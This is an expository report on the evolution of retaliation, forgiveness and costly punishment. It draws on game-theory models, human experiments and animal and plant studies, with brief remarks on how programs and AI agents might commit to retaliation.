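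A strategy called Gradual, which has a much longer memory for defections than tit-for-tat, came ninth. Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments* describes Gradual as answering an opponent's first defection with one defection, its second with two, and its nth with n, then cooperating twice after each punishment to restore cooperation. So a strategy that remembers every past defection can score well if its punishments end and allow cooperation to resume.

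### Dawkins's grudgers

A tournament does not show whether retaliators could spread from small numbers. Richard Dawkins considered this in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), using an imaginary species of bird whose members need others to pick ticks off their heads. Suckers groom any bird that asks. Cheats accept grooming and never return it. Grudgers groom other birds, including strangers, but refuse any that have cheated them.

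In Dawkins's simulation, most of the birds were suckers at first. Cheats exploited them and multiplied until the suckers died out, and the grudgers dwindled too. But then the cheats had few birds left to exploit, since a cheat could exploit each grudger only once, and the grudgers took over. This happens only if the grudgers start above a critical share of the population. Otherwise the cheats take over, and a population of cheats is stable.

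The prisoner's dilemma has a similar threshold. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and that everyone plays either grim trigger, which the Axelrod-Python software library lists under the name "Grudger", or constant defection. Two grudgers get 30 each. A grudger who meets a defector gets 9 and the defector gets 14, while two defectors get 10 each. If x is the grudgers' share of the population, they do better when

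30x + 9(1 − x) > 14x + 10(1 − x),

which holds when x is above 1/17, or about 6 per cent. Tit-for-tat gives the same figure, because it plays exactly like grim trigger against these opponents.

Dawkins's name for the strategy, "Grudger", is a little misleading. His cheats never reform, so a bird that has cheated once will cheat again, and refusing to groom it is prudent. A grudge in the sense used here would have to continue after the evidence stopped supporting it. Grim trigger comes closer, because it kept defecting against Tester after Tester had stopped exploiting its opponents.

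### Errors and the value of forgiveness

As noted earlier, one mistake is enough to set two tit-for-tat players retaliating in turn. A second mistake, as Sigmund explains in *The Social Life of Automata* (1998), may restore cooperation or may tip both players into constant defection. Over a long game, two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half of it alternating and a quarter defecting, for an average of

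¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

When moves are subject to error, two tit-for-tat players do no better in the long run than two players who choose at random. Making the errors rarer doesn't help, because it lengthens the spells of retaliation as much as the spells of cooperation. In *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, Molander (1985) found that performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. When Knight and colleagues gave every move in Axelrod's second tournament a 1 per cent chance of flipping, tit-for-tat fell from first to 28th.

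Molander's remedy was to cooperate unconditionally some of the time. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and still cooperates with probability q after a defection. A higher q ends feuds sooner, but if q is too high, defecting becomes profitable. The best q is therefore the highest one that still deters defection.

Take a very patient opponent who normally gets 3 per round. If it defects once and then goes back to cooperating, it gains 2 immediately. In the next round it meets retaliation with probability 1 − q, which costs it 3. The defection is unprofitable if

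2 ≤ 3(1 − q), or q ≤ 1/3.

An opponent who always defects gets 5 when the generous player forgives and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 1 + 4q. This is no better than 3 if q ≤ 1/2. The lower limit decides, so the generous player should forgive one defection in three. In general,

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

With this rule, a mistaken defection leads on average to two retaliations before one of the players forgives. The rule must be less generous when opponents are less patient. At δ = 0.9, the loss from retaliation, which comes a round later, counts for only 2.7(1 − q), so the limit falls to about 26 per cent. Forgiveness also has to be random, because an opponent who knew which defections would go unpunished could exploit them.

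Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund tested whether this strategy would evolve in *Tit for Tat in Heterogeneous Populations* (1992). They started with about a hundred strategies that differed in how often they forgave. According to Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, constant defection usually won until they added some tit-for-tat, as little as 1 per cent of the population. Defectors then dominated for about 100 generations and nearly wiped out the retaliators. Once the defectors had run out of victims, tit-for-tat spread and got cooperation started, but by about generation 300 generous tit-for-tat had replaced it.

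Other strategies recover from errors without forgiving at random. Under contrite tit-for-tat, which Sigmund also discusses, a player who defects by mistake accepts one round of punishment without retaliating, as in the one-round submission rule described earlier. This strategy handles such mistakes well, but not misperception. If one player wrongly believes that the other has defected, the two can end up punishing each other, each believing that the punishment is justified.

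Evolution can also settle on permanent retaliation. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) simulated a prisoner's dilemma in which players take turns and sometimes err. Some populations settled on a cooperative alliance led by a forgiving strategy, others on constant defection or on grim trigger, which defects forever after a partner's first defection. Errors eventually end all cooperation in a grim-trigger population, but it remains stable because a lone forgiver gains nothing by cooperating with a partner who will never cooperate again.

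More forgiveness is not always better when agents deal with several partners at once. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* examines players whose experience with one partner can affect how they treat another. The more this happened, and the more partners each player had, the less generous cooperators could be while still resisting a defector.

### Who pays for punishment

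So far retaliation has meant refusing to cooperate, which doesn't lower the retaliator's payoff in that round. This works poorly in groups. If five people share the proceeds of a common fund and one contributes nothing, a member who stops contributing in response also hurts the three who did contribute. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this point in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992), and studied punishment aimed only at the offender, which lowers the payoff of whoever carries it out.

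The payoffs in Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, show the difficulty, which is that punishers earn less than cooperators who leave the punishing to others. A contributor pays 1 into a fund, the fund grows by a factor r, and all participants share it equally. A punisher contributes too, and also pays 0.3 for each defector in the group to make that defector lose 1. Suppose r is 3 and a group has three punishers, one cooperator who never punishes, and one defector. Each of the five receives 4 × 3/5 = 2.4 from the fund. After contributions and punishment, the cooperator nets 1.4, each punisher nets 1.1, and the defector, who loses 3 to punishment, ends with −0.6.

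Once punishment has made defection unprofitable, the players who do best are second-order free-riders, who cooperate but leave punishing to others. Selection favours them over punishers whenever there are defectors to punish. When there are no defectors, the two earn the same, but chance can still replace punishers with free-riders. Eventually too few punishers remain to deter defection, and defectors return.

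Punishers also have trouble becoming common, even if there are no second-order free-riders. In *Punishment in bipartite societies* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), every cooperator punishes. A rare punisher faces a group full of defectors and bears the whole cost of punishing them. For groups of five, with r = 4, a cost of 0.1 and a fine of 0.8, punishing cooperators spread only if they start at more than one-sixth of the population.

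Boyd and Richerson addressed second-order free-riding by extending punishment to it. They found that a strategy which cooperates, punishes defectors and punishes anyone who fails to punish can be stable if being punished does enough harm. This resembles Fudenberg and Maskin's chain of threats, except that selection sustains the punishment instead of the agents' calculations. The same mechanism can stabilise any behaviour, including a custom that harms those who follow it and benefits nobody, which is the "anything else" of Boyd and Richerson's title. It explains how such punishers survive once they are common, but not how they become common.

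In *The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment* (2003), written with Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, they later used competition between groups to explain how such punishment could evolve. Contributing reduces an individual's payoff by the same amount however many defectors there are, but punishing reduces it less as defectors become rare. Selection against punishers is therefore weak in a group that has many of them, and their group's advantage over less cooperative groups can outweigh it.

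In another proposal, players can stay out of the game for a small, certain income. When everyone defects, staying out earns more, so most players leave. The groups that still form are small enough that a contributor gets back more than it put in, so cooperation returns. Defectors then exploit it and the cycle starts again. In any cycle, the cooperators who take over may happen to be punishers, and defectors then find it hard to return. Song and colleagues calculated that, with r = 3 and an outside income of 1, the population would consist of punishers 86 per cent of the time.

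They then dropped the assumption that people who stay out have no effect on the fund. When each absentee reduced the fund by 1, the punishers' share of the time fell to 13 per cent, and the population mostly stayed out. When each absentee instead added 1 and the outside income was 0.5, defecting became more attractive than leaving, the cycle broke down, and everyone defected.

In *Emergence of Punishment in Social Dilemma with Environmental Feedback*, Wang, Song and colleagues modelled punishment by a separate population of observers. An observer's payoff depends on whether it punishes and on how cooperative the players are, which punishment influences. They proved that universal punishment and universal cooperation form the only stable outcome if observers who punish do better than those who don't when players cooperate, and do better by more than the cost of punishing when players defect.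 Under these conditions, punishing gives the observer a higher payoff whatever the players do, so the result does not explain where those payoffs come from. Other payoff values produce endless cycles or outcomes that depend on the starting point.

### When punishment does not pay

An experiment with people gives a reason to doubt that selection favours costly punishment. In *Winners Don't Punish* (2008), Anna Dreber, David Rand, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak had 104 participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a third option, paying 1 to make the other player lose 4. The option increased cooperation but not average earnings, because punishment cancelled the gains from the extra cooperation. Participants who punished more also earned less, and the highest earners mostly answered defection with defection, as tit-for-tat does. These are correlations, and people who met nastier partners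 had more occasion to punish. Still, if reproduction had depended on earnings, the heavy punishers would have left fewer offspring.

In the models described above, typically only cooperators can punish, and they can punish only defectors. Rand and Nowak removed this restriction in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games* (2011), so that cooperators, defectors and those who stayed out could all punish any of the others. Punishment then no longer increased cooperation, and selection favoured a good deal of antisocial punishment, in which non-cooperators punish cooperators. Each type could use punishment against the type that would otherwise have replaced it. This undermines the result for voluntary participation in particular, since Rand and Nowak started from the same kind of game.

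Marco Janssen and Clint Bushman (2008) found in *Evolution of Cooperation and Altruistic Punishment when Retaliation Is Possible* that cooperation and punishment evolved much less readily when the punished could retaliate. So evolution can favour costly punishment, but the favourable results depend on punishers being numerous enough, well enough rewarded, or safe from reprisal. A more personal kind of retaliation avoids some of these difficulties because the retaliator keeps more of the benefit.

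### Vengefulness as a commitment

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up the freedom to act sensibly later, because a threat that would harm the person carrying it out is more convincing if that person cannot back out. Jack Hirshleifer, in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), and Robert Frank, in *Passions within Reason* (1988), proposed that anger commits people to such threats. In Frank's example, Smith would like to steal Jones's $200 briefcase. Taking Smith to court would cost Jones $300 in lost earnings, so if Jones is known to be purely self-interested, Smith can expect him to let the theft go. Smith will leave the briefcase alone if he expects Jones to be angry enough to go to court anyway.

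A hypothetical example shows when a disposition to retaliate at a loss would evolve. Suppose that the victim of a theft loses 3 and the thief gains 2, and that if the victim retaliates, the victim loses 1 more and the thief loses 4.

| | Victim | Thief |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0 | 0 |
| Theft from a forgiving victim | −3 | 2 |
| Theft from a vengeful victim | −4 | −2 |

Retaliating after a theft only adds to the victim's loss, but a thief who recognises a vengeful person will leave that person alone. Let p be the probability of recognition, and suppose that thieves rob everyone they do not recognise as vengeful. A forgiving person loses 3 per encounter, while a vengeful person loses nothing with probability p and 4 otherwise, an average of 4(1 − p). This average is less than 3 if p is above 1/4. If p is below 1/4, vengeful people lose more than forgiving ones and die out.

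Even when p is above 1/4, vengeful people need not take over completely. If p is 1/2, thieves fail to recognise half of the vengeful. Once vengeful people make up two-thirds of the population, half of those who look harmless are vengeful, so stealing from harmless-looking people is no longer worthwhile. If the vengeful share rises further, thieves steal only by mistake, and vengeful victims lose more from these mistakes than forgiving ones do. The population therefore settles at about two-thirds vengeful, and the forgiving minority are again second-order free-riders, protected by the others' reputation for revenge.

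Daniel Friedman and Nirvikar Singh analysed a more general model in *Equilibrium Vengeance* (2009). One player decides whether to trust another, who may betray them, and a vengeful victim will accept a loss to hurt the betrayer. Players sometimes make mistakes and can't always tell who is vengeful. Two of the many possible equilibria survive in the long run. One has no vengeful players, and nobody gains from trust. In the other, vengeful and non-vengeful players coexist and both types gain.

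In an earlier paper, *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups* (2004), Friedman and Singh pointed out that a little vengefulness may be worse than none. In the theft example, if the victim retaliated at a quarter of the strength, the victim would lose another 0.25 and the thief would lose 1. The thief would still gain from the theft and would steal anyway, so the victim would lose 3.25 instead of 3, even if everyone recognised the victim's disposition. If vengefulness evolved in small steps, it would then have to pass through a stage at which it brought only losses.

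They also raised the problem of mimicry. Someone who only looks vengeful gets the same protection and, if a thief tries to steal anyway, avoids the cost of retaliating. Mimics therefore do better than the truly vengeful and should multiply. In the example, a threatening appearance deters thieves only while fewer than half of the people who have it are mimics. The signal can survive only if something makes it hard to fake. Frank thought that involuntary signs of emotion, such as facial expressions that few people can produce at will, partly do this. Friedman and Singh relied on small groups, whose members know each other's records and can enforce norms about how vengeful to be.

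Apologies raise a similar problem, since an offender who loses nothing by apologising may apologise and offend again. In the evolutionary model in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, players take revenge when a partner breaks an agreement. Forgiving becomes viable if apologies are sincere, which in the model depends on how much payoff the offender gives up to apologise.

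### Commitment by readable code

In these accounts, anger serves both to make people retaliate when retaliation no longer benefits them and to let others see in advance that they will. A machine can easily perform the first function. A programmed rule to retaliate after a theft will run whether or not retaliation is still useful, and a habit that training has fixed in a neural network might work the same way. The second function is harder because an unfeeling machine has no involuntary blush or scowl, though it may be able to show others its source code.

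In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a single round of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program to choose for it, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both get 3. A player who submits anything else meets defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support any feasible payoffs that give each player at least its minmax payoff. The folk theorem covers the same range for repeated games, but here the players meet only once.

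The threat is credible because the player has handed the decision over to a program, and nobody can reconsider once the programs are running. There is no earlier move to avenge, so the program is responding to what the other program is rather than to anything it has done.

Comparing texts is fragile, since an extra space in one of the programs is enough to cause mutual defection. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) proposed a rule based on behaviour instead. With a small probability, such as 1 per cent, the program cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to itself and copies the result, which is in effect tit-for-tat for a game with only one round. Two such programs simulate each other simulating each other, until at some level one of them cooperates and each level above copies it. Against this rule, a program that always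 defects gets 5 with probability 0.01 and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.04.

In the theft example, readable code would raise the probability of recognition to 1. Thieves would leave the vengeful program alone, it would never have to retaliate, and a forgiving program could not pass for a vengeful one. But this works only if the thief knows that the displayed code is the code that will run and that the owner cannot replace it after the theft. An owner who can replace it will be tempted to, for the same reason that Jones would be tempted to stay out of court.

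Thieves can commit themselves too. Threats cannot deter a program written to steal regardless of what it reads in the victim's code. When it meets a program that always retaliates, the victim loses 4 and the thief loses 2, and both would have done better if either program had backed down. If the victim's owner saw such a thief in advance, they would do better to submit a forgiving program and lose only 3, so the advantage may go to whoever commits first.

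A rival also cannot tell whether a neural network would retaliate just by reading its millions of weights, even though they completely specify its behaviour. The rival would learn more by putting a copy of the network through a simulated theft, provided that the copy responds as the original would to a real one.

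## Revenge in people and sanctions in animals and plants

Evolutionary models can show that selection would favour an agent that retaliates at a loss, but they represent the agent only as a rule for how to act. In a real organism, some internal mechanism produces retaliation, and in people that mechanism usually involves anger. Other animals, and even plants, also impose losses on partners that exploit them, and in many of these cases anger is doubtful or impossible.

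### A system for deterrence

McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak (2013), in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*, argue that natural selection produced both the desire for revenge and forgiveness. Psychologists had long tended to treat the first as a disorder and the second as its cure. Our ancestors were repeatedly exploited, and retaliating was one way to make exploiting them less rewarding. Retaliation works only if the offender remembers the original act, connects the retaliation with it and expects the same response next time. Onlookers who also come to expect retaliation may be deterred too.

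In their theory, revenge changes the offender's welfare tradeoff ratio, a term from the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby and his colleagues for how much one person values another's welfare relative to their own. Someone whose ratio towards you is 1:2 would impose a loss of up to 2 on you to gain 1. Someone with a ratio of 0 would impose any loss on you for the smallest gain. With a negative ratio, they would accept a loss themselves to hurt you.

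People have a monitored ratio, which governs what they do when you might find out and respond, and an intrinsic ratio, which governs what they do even if you could never find out. Someone can therefore be careful around a colleague they fear and criticize him harshly in private. Revenge raises the monitored ratio, so it makes the offender more cautious without making them care about you.

Revenge can also provoke counter-revenge or turn a friend into an enemy. McCullough and colleagues therefore propose a second system, for forgiveness, that inhibits revenge when it would do the victim more harm than good. Forgiveness is most likely when the victim estimates that the offender is unlikely to do harm again and that the relationship is still valuable. The forgiver lets the offender know that the act did harm, and that good relations can resume if it isn't repeated. A victim may also put up with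 a small harm, or avoid the offender if revenge is unlikely to work and the relationship is worth little. On this theory, it is sensible to keep avoiding an offender while the risk of further harm remains, but a grudge that outlasts the risk would no longer serve its purpose.

Karen Ericksen and Heather Horton found evidence that revenge is widespread. They examined records of 186 societies and found that 90 per cent either practised blood feuds or individual redress or had formally outlawed them. Courts tended to replace feuding where outside powers enforced the law. Joshua Jackson, Virginia Choi and Michele Gelfand argue in their 2019 review *Revenge* that researchers should study individual acts of revenge as part of such cultural systems.

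Other findings bear more directly on deterrence. Linda Molm analysed five laboratory studies in which pairs of people could reward or punish each other over 250 consecutive trials. Pairs who punished in response to a punishment or a withheld reward came to reward each other more often, while pairs who punished regardless of what the partner had done rewarded each other less. In a 1977 experiment, a confederate of the experimenters harshly criticised essays by undergraduate men. A day later, the men could give the critic what they believed were electric shocks, and those who expected to change places with the critic afterwards gave weaker shocks. When two men argue in the street, the presence of a third person doubles the likelihood of violence, which is consistent with revenge being partly for an audience.

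*The Neural Systems of Forgiveness* (Billingsley and Losin, 2017) reviews more direct tests of the forgiveness half of the theory. Among more than 350 students in romantic relationships, those who saw less risk of further exploitation were more forgiving on two measures, though the value of the relationship predicted only one. Another study followed 337 people for three weeks after someone close had hurt them. Those who received apologies or other conciliatory gestures tended to see less risk of exploitation and more value in the relationship, and both estimates helped explain why they forgave. The measures were questionnaires, so they record people's stated wish for revenge and not whether they took it.

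### Does revenge need its own system?

In a commentary published with the article, Herbert Gintis objected that people often take revenge when nobody can learn from it. McCullough and colleagues replied with the example of yellow-bellied marmots in Colorado, which still stop feeding and run from a life-sized picture of a wolf, although farmers and ranchers had wiped out the wolves there by the 1930s. Revenge in one-off encounters could be a similar leftover, a possibility that Raihani and Bshary also allow. Gintis doubted that our ancestors' encounters were always observed and repeated, because hunter-gatherers can hide a kill from one another and people today behave differently when their reputation is at stake. The marmot reply is plausible, but if pointless revenge doesn't count against the theory, support for the theory has to come from other evidence, such as the effects of an audience.

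Kieran O'Connor and Gabrielle Adams argued that emotion drives revenge far more than calculation does. They cited people who kept supporting the death penalty after seeing strong evidence that it does not deter. In experiments by Kevin Carlsmith, John Darley and Paul Robinson (2002), people based their recommended sentences on how serious a crime was and hardly at all on how hard such crimes were to detect, although a penalty meant to deter should be harsher when fewer offenders are caught. These results count against the idea that avengers calculate the deterrent effect. As McCullough and colleagues replied, they don't show that revenge evolved for a reason other than deterrence, since its evolved function need not be the avenger's motive. McCullough and colleagues added that they regard emotions as computations too.

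Their own definition counts harm as revenge only if it comes from a mechanism that natural selection shaped for deterrence. By that definition, a driver who rages at a stranger he will never see again is taking revenge, but a rose whose thorns deter animals is not. Because the definition depends on the mechanism's origin, it does not establish what a particular avenger wants, so revenge here means harm as an end in itself.

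Colin Holbrook, Daniel Fessler and Matthew Gervais accepted that anger evolved to deter but saw no need for a separate revenge system. People can already classify events, take another person's perspective, predict the future and look after their reputations, and anger could direct these abilities against an offender. Andrew Dellis and David Spurrett thought a general tendency to reciprocate would explain both returned favours and returned harm. They suggested looking for brain damage that removes one and spares the other. Another commentator, Don Ross, knew of no clear case of brain damage that removed the capacity for revenge but left the rest of a person's emotional life intact. McCullough and colleagues answered that general abilities don't determine how someone reacts to an injury. For example, a person with an excellent memory who cares about their reputation might decide to become known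 for being impossible to upset.

An AI agent may have memory, prediction and a model of what others will think, but in Holbrook and colleagues' account these abilities produce revenge only when anger directs them toward it. An agent without anger would need something else to direct them. Filippo Aureli and Colleen Schaffner described another function of emotion in people and monkeys, which is to keep a running summary of past dealings. An animal need not remember every bite and grooming session if each companion arouses a feeling that reflects them all. A program that feels nothing could keep a similar summary by storing one number per companion and updating it after every encounter.

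Victims also overlook a great deal of harm. Sasha Johnson-Freyd and Jennifer Freyd call this betrayal blindness. A child who depends on a harmful parent may do best not to notice the harm, because noticing could endanger the relationship and pretending not to notice is hard to do reliably. So a victim who doesn't retaliate may have failed to notice the harm rather than forgiven it.

Anger is also too brief to explain a long grudge on its own. Michael Potegal pointed to surveys in which ordinary episodes of anger lasted about half an hour at most, so delayed revenge requires brooding and planning. Aaron Sell proposed that hatred is a separate adaptation. In his account, anger ends when the offender shows more regard for the victim, whereas people who hate someone try to weaken, isolate or remove that person because the person's existence harms them, and an apology does little to end the hatred.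 A grudge that persists despite every attempt to make amends looks more like hatred in Sell's sense than like anger.

### A simpler and older motive

Wiegman thinks the deterrence theory makes revenge too complicated and too recent. To estimate an offender's welfare tradeoff ratio, a victim must tell deliberate harm from accidental harm, because an accident isn't evidence of how much the offender cares about the victim. Researchers have found that ability in only a handful of species besides humans. If revenge requires it, revenge probably evolved no earlier than the primates, yet Wiegman sees behaviour resembling revenge in many other animals, including rodents.

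Wiegman compares the motive for payback to the nest building of the paper wasp, which makes an elaborate nest by following a few simple rules, with no plan of the whole. The motive could similarly be a simple impulse to strike back, while separate abilities, such as learning about causes and social norms, let people keep track of wrongs and judge intentions. He suggests that the impulse originated in contests over territory, mates and rank, which biologists model as a war of attrition. Such a contest harms both rivals for as long as it lasts, and the one that holds out longer gets the prize. An animal that gives up as soon as the fight stops looking worthwhile will therefore often lose to one that keeps fighting without weighing this.

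He doesn't consider the argument decisive. But if he is right, the core of a payback motive is just a trigger and a drive to do harm regardless of later benefits, neither of which rules out machines.

### What people do when they can punish

Much of the evidence about emotion and punishment comes from the common-fund game described earlier, which economists call the public goods game. Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic punishment in humans*, had 240 students play it in groups of four. Each member received 20 units per round, and every unit paid into the fund returned 0.4 to each of the four, so the group gained but the contributor lost 0.6. In half of the rounds, members could then pay 1 unit to reduce another member's earnings by 3. The experimenters reshuffled the groups so that no two people met twice.

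Contributions fell in the six rounds without punishment and rose in the six with it. About 84 per cent of the students punished at least once, and roughly three-quarters of the punishments were by above-average contributors against below-average ones. The punishers could not gain from this, and they knew that only other people would benefit if an offender reformed (Sigmund 2007). They could not build a reputation either, and in several experiments of this type not even the experimenter could tell who had made which choice (Elster 2005).

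Fehr and Gächter concluded that negative emotion is the immediate cause of such punishment. When students imagined a free-rider who contributed far less than the rest of the group, 47 per cent rated their anger at 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. These ratings were for hypothetical cases and didn't measure anger in people who were actually punishing. McCullough and colleagues think the ratings fit ordinary revenge as well as they fit altruism. People who punish to help future groups should punish less as the experiment nears its end, but several studies found that punishers didn't. People also care much more about free-riders who have cost them something. When Jeffrey Carpenter and Peter Matthews let participants punish members of other groups too, 90 per cent never punished outside their own group, and the rest spent about seven times as much on punishing within it.

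In 2004, Dominique de Quervain and colleagues used PET scans to study what motivates people to punish cheaters. Two men, an investor and a trustee, each started with 10 units of money. If the investor sent his 10 to the trustee, the experimenters quadrupled it, leaving the trustee with 50. The trustee could then send back half or keep everything. If he kept everything, the investor was scanned while deciding whether to punish him. The caudate nucleus, part of a brain region involved in reward, was more active when the investor could take real money from the trustee than when he could only assign symbolic points. Investors with stronger activity there also paid more to punish.

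Activity in this region accompanies the reinforcement of behaviour in general, so Billingsley and Losin don't take it as evidence that people enjoy revenge, though the result is often read that way. Their reading makes the result more relevant to machines. If punishing is a reward in the sense that it makes further punishing more likely, it could reinforce a learning algorithm's behaviour in the same way without the algorithm enjoying it.

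In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, say $10, and the other can accept or punish the proposer by refusing, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who turns down $2 gives up $2 to cost the proposer $8. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, yet responders often reject low ones. In all 15 small-scale societies that Joseph Henrich and colleagues studied, rejections became more frequent as offers became less equal. The threat of rejection raises offers, which average about 40 per cent, compared with about 28 per cent when the other player cannot refuse.

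In 2003, Alan Sanfey and colleagues scanned the brains of responders in the ultimatum game. Low offers increased activity in the anterior insula, and the increase was larger when the offer came from a person than from a computer. Responders were more likely to reject an offer when this activity was greater. The anterior insula is active during anger and disgust, but also during hunger, thirst and touch, so the scans are consistent with responders refusing out of anger but don't prove it.

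Some people reject unfair offers even when doing so cannot harm the proposer. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues (2009) changed the rules so that a responder who refused lost their own share while the proposer kept theirs. Between 30 and 40 per cent of responders still rejected unfair offers, compared with 60 to 70 per cent under the usual rules. So perhaps half of the rejections in the ordinary game come from people who would refuse even if it hurt only themselves. The rest could come from a wish to hurt the proposer or to even out the payoffs. When any agent rejects a low offer, the rejection alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent was trying to harm the proposer.

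### Whether punishment helps the group

After more than twenty years of such experiments, researchers still disagreed about whether punishment leaves groups better off, partly because each study varied only one or two features of the game. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features at once, including group size, the number of rounds, the cost of punishment and whether members could talk. The study had 7,100 participants and 360 conditions, and the conditions were paired so that each pair differed only in whether members could punish.

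In the first wave, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what people had. But average earnings, after deducting the costs of punishing, fell from 0.71 to 0.63 on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 that everyone contributes everything. The effect on earnings varied widely between games. In one cluster of similar games, punishment raised earnings by 43 per cent, from 0.56 to 0.80, and in another it lowered them by 44 per cent, from 0.78 to 0.44.

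The figure of 43 per cent is probably too high. Alsobay and colleagues ran each game of the first wave only once, so they had to group the results to estimate the effects, and the most extreme of twenty rough estimates is usually exaggerated. In the second wave they chose 20 new pairs of conditions in advance and repeated each 8 to 12 times. The best result in that wave was a gain of 29 per cent, from 0.63 to 0.81, and the worst was again a loss of 44 per cent.

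Whether members could communicate was the best predictor of how punishment would turn out, and it also changed the influence of other features. Longer games made punishment more effective, but how much more depended on whether the players could talk. A plausible reason is that people who can talk can explain what a punishment is for, though the experiment did not isolate the cause. The result is a reason not to assume that giving groups of artificial agents the power to punish will help just because it increases cooperation.

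### Sanctions in other animals

Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoff Parker reviewed evidence from other species in *Punishment in Animal Societies* (1995). Like Raihani and Bshary, they counted an act as punishment only if the punisher loses by it at first and gains later. They found that animals punish to establish and keep rank, discourage parasites and cheats, discipline offspring and mates, and maintain cooperation. For instance, a male hamadryas baboon bites a female of his group on the neck if she strays, and she follows him more closely afterwards.

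The brown-headed cowbird lays its eggs in other birds' nests and leaves the hosts to raise the young. Jeffrey Hoover and Scott Robinson (2007) removed cowbird eggs from some warbler nests, as a host that rejected them would, and left the eggs in others. Where cowbirds could reach the nests, predators or cowbirds destroyed 56 per cent of nests without the egg but only 6 per cent of those that still had it. When the experimenters kept cowbirds out, no nests were lost, which suggests that cowbirds were responsible for the losses. Cowbirds also gain from the destruction, because warblers that lose a clutch usually build again and the cowbird can lay in the new nest. This apparent revenge requires only that a cowbird wreck any nest without its egg.

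Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish but prefer the larger fish's mucus. A larger fish that loses mucus may chase the cleaner or swim away. To imitate this, Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter (2005) offered cleaners a plate with prawn, which they like, and fish flakes, which they like less. If a cleaner ate prawn, the experimenters either took the plate away or chased the cleaner with it. The cleaners learned to eat more flakes under both treatments.

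Cleaners also punish one another. Nichola Raihani, Grutter and Bshary (2010) let male and female pairs feed from such a plate and removed it as soon as either fish ate prawn. Males chased females that ate prawn, and the females were then less likely to do it again, so the males got longer meals. The male loses his own meal when the female eats prawn, so a tendency to attack whoever has just deprived him of food would explain the chase, even if he has no concern for the client and doesn't predict how the female will behave. He looks like a third party enforcing good conduct because, in nature, the client would be the injured party.

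In chimpanzees, by contrast, an experiment has separated the effect of losing food from the effect of having it stolen. In a study by Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello (2007), a chimpanzee could pull a rope to collapse a table and put the food on it out of everyone's reach. Chimpanzees did this more often when another chimpanzee had stolen the food by pulling the table away from them than when an experimenter had moved the food to the other chimpanzee. In both cases they lost the food and saw another chimpanzee eating it, and pulling the rope did not get it back.

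*Chimpanzees Are Vengeful But Not Spiteful*, by Jensen and colleagues, uses "spiteful" more narrowly than this report does, to mean harming others merely because they are better off. The chimpanzees' behaviour is much closer to revenge than a cowbird's, because it depends on who was responsible and brings no immediate benefit. It could still be instrumental, since the chimpanzees knew each other and a thief that loses its food may steal less in future. They also seem to retaliate only on their own behalf. Katrin Riedl and colleagues (2012) gave dominant chimpanzees the chance to punish a thief that had robbed another chimpanzee, but the dominant chimpanzees did not take it.

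### Sanctions in plants

Soybeans and other legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in nodules, which are small swellings on their roots. The bacteria fix nitrogen from the air, turning it into a form the plant can use, and the plant supplies them with sugar and oxygen. Fixing nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could use to reproduce, and many strains may share one plant, so a strain that fixed none could still benefit from the nitrogen fixed by the others.

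Toby Kiers and colleagues (2003), in *Host Sanctions and the Legume–Rhizobium Mutualism*, tested what happens to root bacteria that stop providing nitrogen to their host plant. They replaced the air around roots carrying a normally cooperative strain with a mixture of argon and oxygen, which left the bacteria almost no nitrogen to fix. They did this to whole plants, half of a root system and single nodules. In each case, the bacteria that could not fix nitrogen reproduced about half as much as the others. Less oxygen was reaching them, which suggested that the plant had reduced the supply.

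Biologists agree more about this result than about what to call it. Glen Weyl and colleagues (2010) distinguished punishment that evolved to deal with cheats and burdens the punisher from feedback, in which bacteria do well when their host does well. They concluded that the published evidence on legumes fitted feedback better. Megan Frederickson (2013) argued that cheating bacteria are too rare to have driven the evolution of sanctions, and that the plant's response probably evolved for some other purpose. A plant that sends resources to whichever parts are productive would starve an idle nodule even without an adaptation against cheating.

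Either way, a partner that contributes less ends up with less, and no emotion is involved. This requires only a way to detect what the partner is supplying and a response that cuts support when the supply drops. Unlike deterrence, the sanction works even if the bacteria don't understand or detect it, because uncooperative strains leave fewer descendants. A program could easily impose this kind of sanction.

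Cutting off an idle nodule saves the plant resources, however, so the harm to the bacteria is a by-product and not revenge. A tit-for-tat player likewise loses nothing by defecting against a defector. Nobody has shown that a soybean will give up anything to hurt bacteria, or that it would find another way to hurt them if an experimenter maintained their oxygen supply. The bacteria in Kiers's experiment had not cheated, since the experimenters had taken away the nitrogen the bacteria needed.

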